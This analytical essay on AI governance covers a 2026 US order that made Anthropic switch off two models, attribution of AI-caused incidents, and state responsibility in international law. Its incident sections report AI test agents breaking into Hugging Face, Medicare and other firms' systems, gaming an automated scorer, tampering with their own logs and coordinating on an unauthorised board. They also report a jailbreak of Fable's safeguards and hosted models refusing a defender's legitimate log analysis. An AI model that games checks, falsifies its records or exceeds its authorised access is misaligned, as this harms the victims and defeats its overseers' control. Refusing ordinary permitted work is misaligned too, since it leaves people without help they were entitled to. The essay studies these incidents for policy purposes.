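### The argument that norms for states miss their target

Critics of a cyber-style agreement for AI reason roughly as follows:

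1. The UN cyber norms tell states how to behave.
2. A norm can limit harm only if those it addresses can produce or withhold the harmful effects.
3. Companies, not states, hold the most powerful AI models.
4. So norms addressed to states will miss their target.

Komaitis (2026), in *The Internet Had a North Star*, comes close to this view. He criticises the UN's Geneva Dialogue for putting governments at the centre and only consulting companies, open-source developers and civil society. He points out that private laboratories produce frontier models and that a few companies own much of the computing infrastructure. He contrasts this with the internet, where engineers wrote the standards, companies built the services and governments set broad public policy. He wants the groups that are now only consulted to share power over AI.

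The first three steps are mostly sound, but the conclusion does not follow. A government can withhold a model's effects either by having the model itself or by having legal power over the company that runs it. If a government can make a company switch off a model, a norm addressed to that government may still work. Some of the norms already depend on this indirect control. For example, states promised to protect critical infrastructure and keep supply chains sound, although companies run much of both. The practical question is whether a government can control a frontier model that it neither built nor runs, which is separate from whether international law makes a state answerable for its companies' conduct.

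### The American order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with added safeguards that blocked or redirected requests about cybersecurity and some other dangerous subjects. Mythos 5 itself was available only to approved users. Three days later, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that it needed a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times based on a copy of the letter. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain what danger had prompted the order.

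The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and had disabled both models worldwide by that night. Its other models stayed available.

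The government and Anthropic gave different accounts of why the government acted. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the government's version, as told by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, which he compared to making a cyber weapon operable. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the partner was Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies some of its computing power.

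Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without the government's evidence. But the episode does show that the expertise was in companies. Although US officials and Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before its release, governments learned of the problem that led to the order from another company.

**The legal basis.** Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, by which the Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs an export licence, with immediate effect. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies the two grounds that Lutnick cited:

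- a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security;
- a regulation that allows a licence requirement where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Both were doubtful grounds for this order. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the order applied to foreigners from every country. More fundamentally, someone who uses a hosted model sends a question and gets an answer, but never receives the model's weights. The Commerce Department had said in three advisory opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not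 cover it.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds unpersuasive an argument the government could make based on distillation, in which a rival copies a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Programmers can also reconstruct a program's human-readable source code from its machine code, with difficulty, yet the regulations do not treat giving the machine code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada raised the question of statutory authority in a lawsuit on 23 June.

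On 26 June Lutnick let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) puts their number at more than 100 companies and institutions. On 30 June, 18 days after the original letter, he withdrew the licence requirement for both models. According to the withdrawal letter, which Mint's *‘We'll begin restoring access tomorrow’* quotes via Reuters, Anthropic had agreed to address the models' security risks, work with the government on standards and releases for future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

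### What the order means for state norms

The order is strong evidence that a government can withhold a hosted model within hours, even one it neither owns nor runs. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model, so there was no established procedure to speed it up. The argument that state norms miss their target is therefore too simple for hosted models, because a norm could reach Anthropic through the US government.

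A government may not need a formal order to restrict a model's release. While the restrictions on Anthropic were in force, OpenAI agreed to the government's request to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners, though it said that such a process should not become the long-term default. Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, describe the agreement as a response to pressure from the administration.

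It is less certain how far an international agreement could rely on this power. Anthropic complied, but a judge might have found that the order exceeded the Commerce Department's authority. Congress could remove this doubt by passing a law. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that in July two members of the House, one from each party, proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act" after an OpenAI agent in testing had hacked a technology start-up. That incident showed that a model can cause harm before its developer releases it to anyone. An order that stops customers from using a model would not prevent this, because the company would still have the weights and the staff who run tests on them.

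The power to switch off models is also useful only if officials know when to use it. In June, officials relied on a warning from Amazon, which had mixed interests, and then disagreed with the developer about what it meant. A state could sincerely accept a norm against releasing dangerous models and still fail to notice that one of its companies was about to release one. This was less of a problem for the UN cyber norms in 2015, at least for military operations, because the agencies that would have to hold back knew their own tools.

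The power is also confined to very few governments. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI and online safety, said the suspension affected customers in Britain as well as the United States and raised the issue of technological sovereignty, according to AM.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*, an Estonian report. Britain can regulate how a company offers a model to British users, but it could not have made Anthropic turn Fable off worldwide or turn it back on. Most UN members are in the same position or a weaker one. If they agreed to a norm on the release of frontier models, they would be promising something they cannot deliver, and the promise that matters to them would have to come from the United States or China.

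### China's power over its developers, and published weights

Chinese law gives the government extensive formal power over AI companies. Rules that took effect in 2023 require public generative AI services that could influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work. Since 2021, companies that make software and network equipment have had to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days of learning of them. If a Chinese company uses a model to find flaws in its own products, the state may therefore learn of them before the public does.

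These rules suggest that a norm addressed to China would also reach its AI laboratories. They do not show how closely officials supervise model development or whether they would restrain a domestic company for the sake of other countries. The same doubt applies to the United States. When Lutnick lifted the restrictions on Fable, he spoke of strengthening American leadership in AI, which is a different aim from protecting foreigners from American models.

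A government's legal power over a developer has much less effect once the developer has published a model's weights. The government can stop the company from publishing the next model and prosecute people in its own territory for misusing the last one, but it cannot reach copies abroad. Open-weight models have so far trailed the strongest hosted ones, which limits what their users can do at any given time. But CSIS finds that moderately skilled attackers gain the most from AI, and they may not need the strongest model. They know enough to check a model's output, but previously lacked the staff to work quickly and at scale.

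For open-weight models, a norm addressed to states would have to influence the decision to publish, because once the weights are published, anyone with the necessary hardware and skill has the decisive capability. The leak of EternalBlue similarly made a capability available to anyone able to use it, but Microsoft's patch protected every computer on which it was installed. A published model can keep searching other software for new flaws even after one flaw is patched.

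## Finding out who caused a harm

The US government could have Fable switched off within hours because it knew which company ran the model. After an attack or an accident, officials may not know which company's system did the damage. Even if they do, they may disagree about why it happened and who should have prevented it.

**Technical attribution** uses evidence to establish which machine, system or person carried out an act. **Political attribution** is a government or company's decision to publicly name the party responsible. Either can happen without the other, since an intelligence agency may identify an attacker and not say so publicly, and a minister may accuse a rival state on thin evidence. **Legal attribution** treats an act as that of a particular state or person under a legal rule, and has separate tests.

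Investigating a cyber incident usually means finding out who did it, because somebody intended the damage. With AI, investigators may learn that quickly and still not know what caused the harm. If an AI agent in a hospital deletes patient records, for example, the hospital will probably soon find out which system did it. But the developer may have trained the model badly, or the deployer (the organisation that set up the agent) may have given it access it did not need. The user may have written a careless instruction, or the model may have done something nobody could have expected. More than one of these may be true.

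### How investigators trace a cyber attack

Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, drew on interviews with investigators to describe how this work is done in practice. They reject the common view that a case is either solvable or not. Investigators reduce their uncertainty by degrees, at three levels:

- **technical**: how the intruders got in and what they did;
- **operational**: how the attack worked as a whole, and what sort of attacker could have carried it out;
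- **strategic**: who was responsible, why they did it, and what response would be appropriate.

Technical clues include the servers that attackers use, the files they look for and the code they leave behind. Attackers often reuse code and servers to save effort, which can link one operation to another. Researchers were reasonably sure that the people who wrote Stuxnet also wrote a spying program called Duqu, because the two shared code that was not widely available. Attackers' working hours can also be a clue. When the United States indicted five Chinese army officers in 2014, prosecutors noted that the hackers' systems were active during office hours in Shanghai and went quiet at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends.

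Uncertainty usually grows as investigators move from the technical level to the strategic one. Forensic evidence may show exactly how an intruder got in, but code rarely reveals a motive, so investigators need other sources, such as intercepted calls or informants. Investigators of Moonlight Maze, a series of intrusions into American government networks that came to light in 1998, even checked old overhead photographs to see whether suspected buildings had acquired new communications equipment. They eventually attributed the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. Rid and Buchanan conclude that states with strong intelligence agencies are better at attribution than even very capable companies.

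They also find that the damage often determines how much effort goes into a case. If an intrusion does no obvious harm, the victim may not investigate at all.

### Why naming Russia took months

The NotPetya cyberattack struck on 27 June 2017. Ukraine's security service accused Russia within days, but Britain and the United States did not publicly name the Russian military until 15 February 2018, seven and a half months later. The Washington Post reported that the CIA had reached the same conclusion with high confidence in November 2017, so at least two months of the delay seem to have come after the CIA reached that conclusion.

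Attribution took longer in the SolarWinds case, mainly because nobody noticed the intrusion for about nine months. Russian spies hid malicious code in updates to network management software from SolarWinds, an American company. Customers, including several US government departments, began receiving the updates in March 2020. The security company FireEye found the code and disclosed it on 13 December. On 5 January 2021 US agencies described the operation as likely Russian, and on 15 April the White House formally named Russia's foreign intelligence service and announced sanctions. That was four months after the disclosure and about thirteen months after the first malicious updates.

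Even after a government has identified the culprit, it may delay a public accusation until allies will join it or sanctions are ready, or because it fears exposing its sources. The date of the accusation is therefore a poor measure of how hard it was to find the culprit.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for others to download. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives most of the dates:

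- **11–13 July**: the attack, which had begun in earnest on 8 July, reached its peak.
- **16 July**: Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.
- **17 July**: OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's own data.
- **19 July**: one of OpenAI's internal monitoring tools raised an alert.
- **20 July**: OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.
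- **21 July**: OpenAI said so publicly.
- **26 August**: OpenAI published a technical report, and two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published theirs.

Hugging Face had a good record of what the intruder did. It used AI to analyse more than 17,000 logged events and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the usual days. It could tell that an autonomous agent system had run the whole operation. But the company said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it did not know which model the agents ran on, or even whether that model was hosted or open-weight.

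Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with other companies' hosted frontier models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from someone planning one. The company instead used an open-weight model on its own computers.

OpenAI, meanwhile, had the evidence to identify the agents but had not put it together. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed warning signs in its own systems weeks earlier. Its public admission still came just eight days after the peak of the attack ended, far sooner than the United States named Russia in either earlier case. This comparison overstates how quickly AI harms can be attributed, though, because OpenAI was identifying itself and chose to admit what it found, whereas Russia has never admitted responsibility for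 NotPetya.

Finding out why the agents attacked took longer. OpenAI (2026) first said that the agents had broken in to get the solutions to a cybersecurity test. Five weeks later, METR and Redwood reported that the agents could already produce the answers and had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting answers they had not properly earned. By then, METR and Redwood had identified about 1,200 agents that exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, about 700 of which joined the attack.

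Motive was harder to establish than method here, which fits the pattern Rid and Buchanan describe. This was true even though the investigators had a written record of the attackers' reasoning, which cyber investigators almost never have. Such records are useful, but a model's written reasoning may not fully reflect what produces its behaviour.

### Breaches that nobody had noticed

OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to review its own tests. The review, described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day the company had found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July.

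It initially reached two of the three, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Without the Hugging Face case, these breaches might have stayed unknown for much longer.

Google was slower to disclose its breaches. In May its Gemini model got into the systems of three companies during a test conducted by Irregular, a Tel Aviv security firm that had also worked on Anthropic's tests. Irregular told all the affected AI laboratories about the problem in late July, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Google confirmed the breaches on 18 September, after a Wall Street Journal report. Sabin (2026) notes in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google had been one of the few AI laboratories that had not disclosed such a lapse.

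Google said that Gemini had stopped in each case before doing further damage. It saw no need to announce this publicly because its safety checks had worked as intended. A spokesperson also said the company had notified the authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Google may be right that the harm was small, but the public had no way to judge that until a newspaper found out.

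| Case | When it happened | Who named the responsible party, and when | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya | 27 June 2017 | Britain and the United States, 15 February 2018 | 7½ months |
| SolarWinds | From March 2020 | United States, 15 April 2021 | About 13 months |
| Hugging Face | Peak on 11–13 July 2026 | OpenAI, 21 July 2026 | 8 days |
| Anthropic's tests | From April 2026 | Anthropic, 30 July 2026 | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
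| Google's tests | May 2026 | Google, 18 September 2026 | About 4 months |

The delays have different causes. Everyone could see NotPetya's damage, but identifying the attacker and agreeing to accuse it took time. In Anthropic's case, nobody looked at the logs for three months, and identification took about a day once someone did. In Google's case, much of the delay came after the company knew.

The three AI cases are also unusual in that developers found or confirmed their own agents' involvement. An incident that a developer missed or chose to hide would not appear in the table.

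### Is AI as hard to attribute as a cyber attack?

AI could make it harder to find out who caused a harm, because some of the clues that cyber investigators rely on come from human habits. An agent does not need breaks, and it can write in fluent English whoever is directing it. It can also write new code for each operation instead of reusing old code. If attackers hand more of the work to agents, investigators will probably learn less from these clues about the people behind the attacks.

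A hosted model can leave better evidence than most human attackers do. Its operator can record which account used it, what the user asked for, what the model wrote and which tools it used. The operator may therefore be able to trace in a day an attack that the victim could not trace at all. Rid and Buchanan thought states had the advantage in attribution because they could draw on the widest range of sources, but when an attack uses a hosted model, a private company may hold the most important source.

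**The difficulty is that the company may also be at fault.** OpenAI gave outside investigators six days on its premises and let them see a great deal, including about 1,300 agent transcripts with the models' raw reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) states that, except where noted, the company removed nothing important to the investigators' conclusions.

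But OpenAI asked them to examine only 7–13 July. That period covers the attack but not how the agents' behaviour developed, which OpenAI traced back to May. It also leaves out the week in which OpenAI failed to realise what its agents had done. On those questions the public mostly has to rely on OpenAI's own report. Forlini points out that this report omitted the exact prompt OpenAI's researchers gave the agents.

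The logs may not be reliable either. In the Hugging Face case, the agents made a large effort to tamper with records of their own actions so that the scorer would accept their answers. Investigators discovered the tampering, so some evidence survived. Still, a log is safer if the agent it describes cannot write to it and someone other than the developer holds a copy.

**A hosted model's logs contain less information about a malicious user.** In November 2025 Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002, had manipulated its coding assistant Claude Code to attack about thirty organisations, including financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic had detected the activity in mid-September, banned the accounts and investigated for about ten days. It said it had high confidence in its attribution to China.

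Security researchers criticised the evidence because Anthropic had published no addresses, file signatures or other indicators that defenders could look for in their own networks. It also had not explained what connected the accounts to the Chinese state.

The criticism is stronger against the claim about China than against the claim about Claude. Anthropic had records of the conversations, so it was well placed to know what the users had asked Claude to do. But those records are unlikely to show who employed the users. To establish that, Anthropic would need the other kinds of intelligence that Rid and Buchanan describe. It may have had such intelligence, but outsiders could not check. A company that sells AI for cyber defence also has some interest in publicising a dramatic attack, although this one involved misuse of its own product.

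**Investigators have less evidence when an attacker uses an open-weight model.** When someone runs such a model on their own computers, the developer receives no record of its use. Investigators have only the traces on the victim's network and whatever they can learn from the attacker's servers or from intelligence sources.

When AI agents carry out an attack, the evidence will probably reveal more about what the agents did than about who was behind them. One example is the attack on Taiwanese government systems on 1–4 July 2026, which the Israeli security firm Dream described as "near-autonomous", according to ExecutiveBiz, a trade publication for American government contractors. The attackers used the open-source agents Hermes and OpenClaw in twelve waves, compromised 85 government user accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. ExecutiveBiz's account details the agents' actions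 but describes the people behind them only as suspected Chinese operatives.

Open-source agents can direct a hosted model over the internet, so their use doesn't necessarily mean the model is open-weight. ExecutiveBiz does not identify the model in the Taiwanese case. If it was hosted, the company running it may have logs that could help investigators. An investigation involving an open-weight model is much like an ordinary cyber case, and possibly harder because fewer human habits are visible.

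Attribution is roughly as hard for open-weight AI models as it is in cyber. For hosted models, it is easier to identify which system acted, provided that someone independent can see the logs. Identifying the person or state behind an account remains difficult in both AI and cyber.

### What brought about the agents' behaviour

Under a common test of causation, a condition is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. In the Hugging Face intrusion, many conditions might meet this test. OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse cyber tasks to measure their abilities. It set tasks that were possibly unsolvable and let the models work on them at great length, and its monitoring did not alert the staff in charge. A supplier's software had an unknown flaw, and Hugging Face had weaknesses of its own. If any one of these had been absent, the attack might not have happened, or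 might have ended sooner.

The test therefore identifies too many causes to be useful for deciding what to fix first. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news story on the company's report, OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) as of security.

Anthropic, by contrast, regards its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, because it had wrongly told Claude in the prompts that Claude was in a simulation without internet access. The error came from a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

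That explains how the models reached real systems, but not everything they did there. Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company and continued. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet, then reasoned that it was in a simulation after all. An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. All three had received the same false assurance, so the differences suggest that behaviour also depended on the model. The differences are weak evidence because each model was working on a different task. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from them, though it concedes that Mythos 5's conduct fell short of what it wants.

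If a badly configured test caused the problem, the developer can repair the test, but if the model caused it, the same behaviour might appear in front of customers and the developer may have to retrain the model. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to prefer the explanation that the test was at fault, even when they are sincere.

AI makes one part of this easier, because investigators can run a model again with one condition changed, such as an accurate prompt, and count how often it still attacks. They cannot do this with a human hacker. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about which systems were off limits would probably have prevented the incidents, and repeated runs could test this. It was discussing a review in which METR would get all the transcripts and some access to the models. An outside reviewer needs both, because transcripts only record what happened, and the reviewer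 has to run the models to test what would have happened under other conditions.

### Harms with no single event

Some of the harms people fear from AI involve no single event that could start an investigation. Employers may hire fewer junior staff, or doctors who depend on an AI system to read scans may become worse at reading them unaided. There may be millions of logs, but no single log records the harm.

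Researchers have to estimate AI's effect on hiring by comparing groups of jobs. Suppose firms hired 100 junior programmers a year before AI coding tools arrived and 70 a year afterwards, while hiring in similar jobs that AI barely affects fell from 100 to 90. An economist might attribute 20 of the drop of 30 to AI and the other 10 to a weaker economy. This assumes that hiring in the two groups would have fallen equally without AI, which is often open to dispute.

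Even if the estimate is right, no rejected applicant can show that theirs was one of the 20 posts. The figure does not identify a responsible company either, because employers made the hiring decisions and used models from several developers. Lawyers have dealt with statistical causes before, notably in tobacco cases, but smoking raises the risk of lung cancer so much that a doctor can say it probably caused a particular smoker's illness. AI's effects on jobs may be large in total but much less clear in any one case.

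If an AI system worsens people's judgement, the main obstacle to showing this may be timing. A researcher can test doctors without the system and compare their results with their own earlier ones, or with those of colleagues who never used it. Once nearly everyone uses the system, there may be no such colleagues left, so hospitals and schools would need to measure people's unaided skills before adopting these tools widely.

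Cyber attribution offers little help with any of this because its methods trace an incident back to an actor, and these harms become visible only in aggregate data.

### Identifiers, logs and legal presumptions

One proposed remedy is to give agents identifiers. When an agent contacted a website or another agent, it would present a credential showing which system it was and who had deployed it. Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026), in *From TCP/IP to MCP*, see an opportunity for this in the new protocols for how agents communicate with tools and each other. The US standards agency NIST has supported a concept paper on agent identity.

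The internet's history is a reason to start early. Its original protocols had no way to verify a message's stated source, so attackers could pretend to be a trusted computer. Bucknall and colleagues argue that adding security to a protocol gets harder and more expensive once many people depend on it.

Identifiers would help most with accidents involving agents that a company had deliberately put online. They would help less against criminals, who could remove them from an open-weight system or steal someone else's. They might not have helped Hugging Face either, because OpenAI never meant its test agents to reach the open internet and so would have had little reason to give them credentials for use there. The agents also used stolen credentials during the attack.

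**Duties to keep logs** address another weakness, that the evidence may be gone by the time anyone looks. The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications, to build in automatic logging. Developers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. That may be too short, since the SolarWinds operation went unnoticed for about nine months. The duties do not apply yet, and the Act generally exempts testing before a product reaches the market. Agents caused several of the 2026 incidents during such testing.

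Keeping a log does not give an injured person access to it. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence if the claim is plausible. The claimant must still normally prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. The directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product.

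The Directive then allows courts to presume some of what the claimant would otherwise have to prove:

- **A defect**, if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.
- **A causal link**, if the claimant has shown that the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes.
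- **Either or both**, if the technical complexity of the case makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or the causal link is likely.

The company can try to disprove any of these. The rules still change its incentives, because it could lose the case by withholding a log. The claimant also does not have to explain exactly what happened inside a model, which even the developer may be unable to do.

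But the Directive compensates only individuals, so neither Hugging Face nor the companies that Claude and Gemini broke into could claim under it. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property unless the owner uses it only for work, and the loss or corruption of data that the owner does not use for work at all. It does not cover lost income without one of these harms, so someone who cannot find a first job because employers now use AI has no claim under it. The European Commission had proposed a separate law with similar presumptions for a wider range of AI claims, but withdrew it in 2025.

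## Whether a state answers for its AI companies

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. OpenAI found out in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, said Australia had voiced its "extreme concern" to Sam Altman, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

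To hold the US government responsible as well, Australia would need a rule of international law. It could rely on legal attribution, which would treat the intrusion as an act of the United States. Or it could rely on due diligence, which requires a state to take reasonable steps against harm to other states that it knows is coming from its territory. Under due diligence, a state is responsible only for its own failure to act.

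### When a company's act is also the state's

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the tests for attribution in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts often rely on them. They start from the rule that a state does not answer for private people and companies merely because they are its nationals or operate on its territory. Four of the articles describe when a state does answer for an act:

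- **State organs (article 4).** A ministry, court, army, local council or other part of the state carries out the act.
- **Governmental authority (article 5).** The law empowers a private body to do public work, and the body is doing that work at the time. A railway company with police powers acts for the state when it uses those powers, but not when it sells tickets.
- **Direction or control (article 8).** Private people or companies carry out the act on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control.
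- **Adoption (article 11).** The state afterwards acknowledges the act and adopts it as its own. Merely approving of it is not enough.

An AI company acting for itself meets none of these tests by default. OpenAI is not part of the US government, and it was not exercising public authority when its agent researched Australian medical spending. The US government has also shown no sign of adopting the conduct of OpenAI's agents as its own. Thinkable Review's *Why We Must Tackle AI through Laws, not Bureaucratic Regulations* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has insisted that creators are liable for what they build.

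Article 8 leaves the most room for argument, because "control" could mean many things. The International Court of Justice read it narrowly in 1986, in a case about the contras, Nicaraguan rebels whom the US government funded and equipped. The court held the United States responsible for its own support of the contras, but the contras' violations of the laws of war would have counted as American acts only if the United States had "effective control of the military or paramilitary operations" in which they took place.

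In 1999 an appeals chamber of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred a looser test, "overall control", for organised armed forces. That test still required the state to pay for military operations and help plan and supervise them. A government that lets a company test AI agents doesn't pay for the tests or help plan and supervise them.

Article 8 is about control that a state actually exercises over a particular operation. A power to intervene is not enough, because otherwise states would answer for almost everything that businesses on their territory do. The June 2026 order that made Anthropic switch off two models therefore does not prove that the US government controls its AI companies in this sense. The Commission's commentary treats even a state-owned company as separate from the state unless the company exercises public authority or the state uses its ownership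 to bring about the act in question. The same rule would apply to a Chinese developer with state shareholders.

The result could be different if a government agency ran the agent. Under article 7, a state answers for its organs even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. If an American intelligence agency had run the agent that entered the Medicare website, the United States probably could not have escaped responsibility by pointing out that nobody told the agent to break in. A court would still have to decide whether the agent's unplanned behaviour counts as the agency's conduct.

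A state can also be responsible for failing to prevent a private act. After militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice held that Iran had breached its duty to protect the embassy, though it did not treat the seizure itself as Iran's act. The occupation became Iran's act later, when its leaders approved it and decided to continue it.

### The duty to prevent harm from a state's territory

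Iran had a specific duty to protect diplomats. For harm done through computer networks, the nearest equivalent is norm (c) of the eleven UN cyber norms, in which the UN Group of Governmental Experts asked states in 2015 not to "knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts" that involve information and communications technologies. UNIDIR's *Due Diligence in Cyberspace* (2023) traces this norm to the older principle of due diligence.

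Governments disagree about whether due diligence binds them in cyberspace. *Due diligence*, a guide from the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre CCDCOE, lists Israel, New Zealand, Britain and Canada among those that have presented it as a voluntary norm. Australia, the Czech Republic and Estonia are among those that regard it as law, and the guide also treats it as law. If the voluntary view is correct, Australia could criticise the United States for falling short of the norm but could not claim a breach of law on that ground.

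Two older cases support a legal duty that is wider than the norm. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in the Corfu Channel, in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had not warned approaching ships. The court said that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory for "acts contrary to the rights of other States". This wording does not require another state to have carried out the act.

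In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, the tribunal held in 1941 that Canada was responsible in international law for the conduct of a smelter owned by a private Canadian company. Sulphur dioxide from the smelter, at Trail, British Columbia, had drifted across the border and damaged crops and trees in the state of Washington. The tribunal also set rules for limiting the fumes. It confined a state's duty to prevent such damage to cases of "serious consequence" in which there is "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury.

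*Trail Smelter* is the best precedent for holding a state responsible for an AI company, but it is less useful when a government accepts no responsibility. Canada had already agreed in a 1935 treaty to pay for earlier damage and to let the tribunal decide the rest. The smelter also stayed in one place and polluted for years, so Canada knew where the harm was coming from.

### What the norm assumes

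**The state knew.** In *Corfu Channel*, the judges would not assume that Albania knew about the mines merely because they were in its waters. But they let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence, since a victim can rarely investigate on another state's territory. Albania was watching that coast closely, and the judges concluded that its lookouts would have noticed anyone laying the mines.

An AI agent's activity is much less visible to a government. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion only through a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. A government also does not automatically know what its companies know.

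A stricter version of the duty would cover what a state should have known. That version became more plausible after OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. In The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, made a similar point about companies. He said that now that such incidents have begun to happen, it "shouldn't be so hard" to prove that a developer could have anticipated one.

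**Territory is the right link between a state and a harmful act.** An American company could run an agent in a Norwegian data centre, supervised by staff in London, and the agent could reach Australia through Singapore. Each of the other four countries could say that the main responsibility lay elsewhere. Australia's position, which CCDCOE quotes, covers harmful acts "originating from or routed through" a state's territory, if the state knows about them and can end them.

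Which state can stop a hosted model is a better guide to responsibility than where the model runs. Norway could shut down the data centre, but the company might then move the agent to another country. The United States could order the company itself to stop, as it did with Anthropic. For an open-weight model, the country where someone runs a copy may be the only one able to stop that copy, even if the developer is Chinese or American.

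Under the 2001 articles, a company's act can be internationally wrongful only if it is attributable to a state and breaches one of that state's obligations. Read literally, norm (c) applies when, for example, Russia attacks Australia through servers in the Netherlands. It does not apply when OpenAI's agent breaks into an Australian website on its own account, because OpenAI has no such obligation under international law.

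The next successful expert group weakened this objection in 2021 by explaining that states should not let non-state actors use their territory for such acts either. The group presumably meant acts that would be wrongful if a state committed them, since its explanation would otherwise add little. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, by members of the non-profit Partnership on AI, goes further. It says states "arguably" have a duty to exercise care over AI agents that companies develop or deploy on their territory, whether the harm comes from misuse or malfunction. It also argues that this duty covers harm to private companies and individuals abroad.

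This broad reading fits *Trail Smelter* better than the literal one does. But Just Security also acknowledges that an agent's acts are not directly attributable to a state, and that states usually answer for foreseeable harm, while an agent's behaviour may not be foreseeable.

Some lawyers would instead make due diligence a test of attribution. A state that failed to supervise a company would then answer for the company's act as if the state had committed it. This would be a large change from the effective control test, and CCDCOE does not adopt this approach.

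### What happened at the Medicare portal

The agent was an internal OpenAI system without the usual safeguards of a public model. It had tried and failed to get non-public medical data from another Australian agency before turning to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. The intrusion was between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia (18 June in California).

When the portal refused some of its requests, the agent got around the restrictions. OpenAI later told the Australian government by email that the model had made the server run instructions without a private account or password. The model read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server.

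OpenAI's own description makes it hard to accept that this was only the reading of published information and not a hack, though Thinkable Review mentions some doubt.

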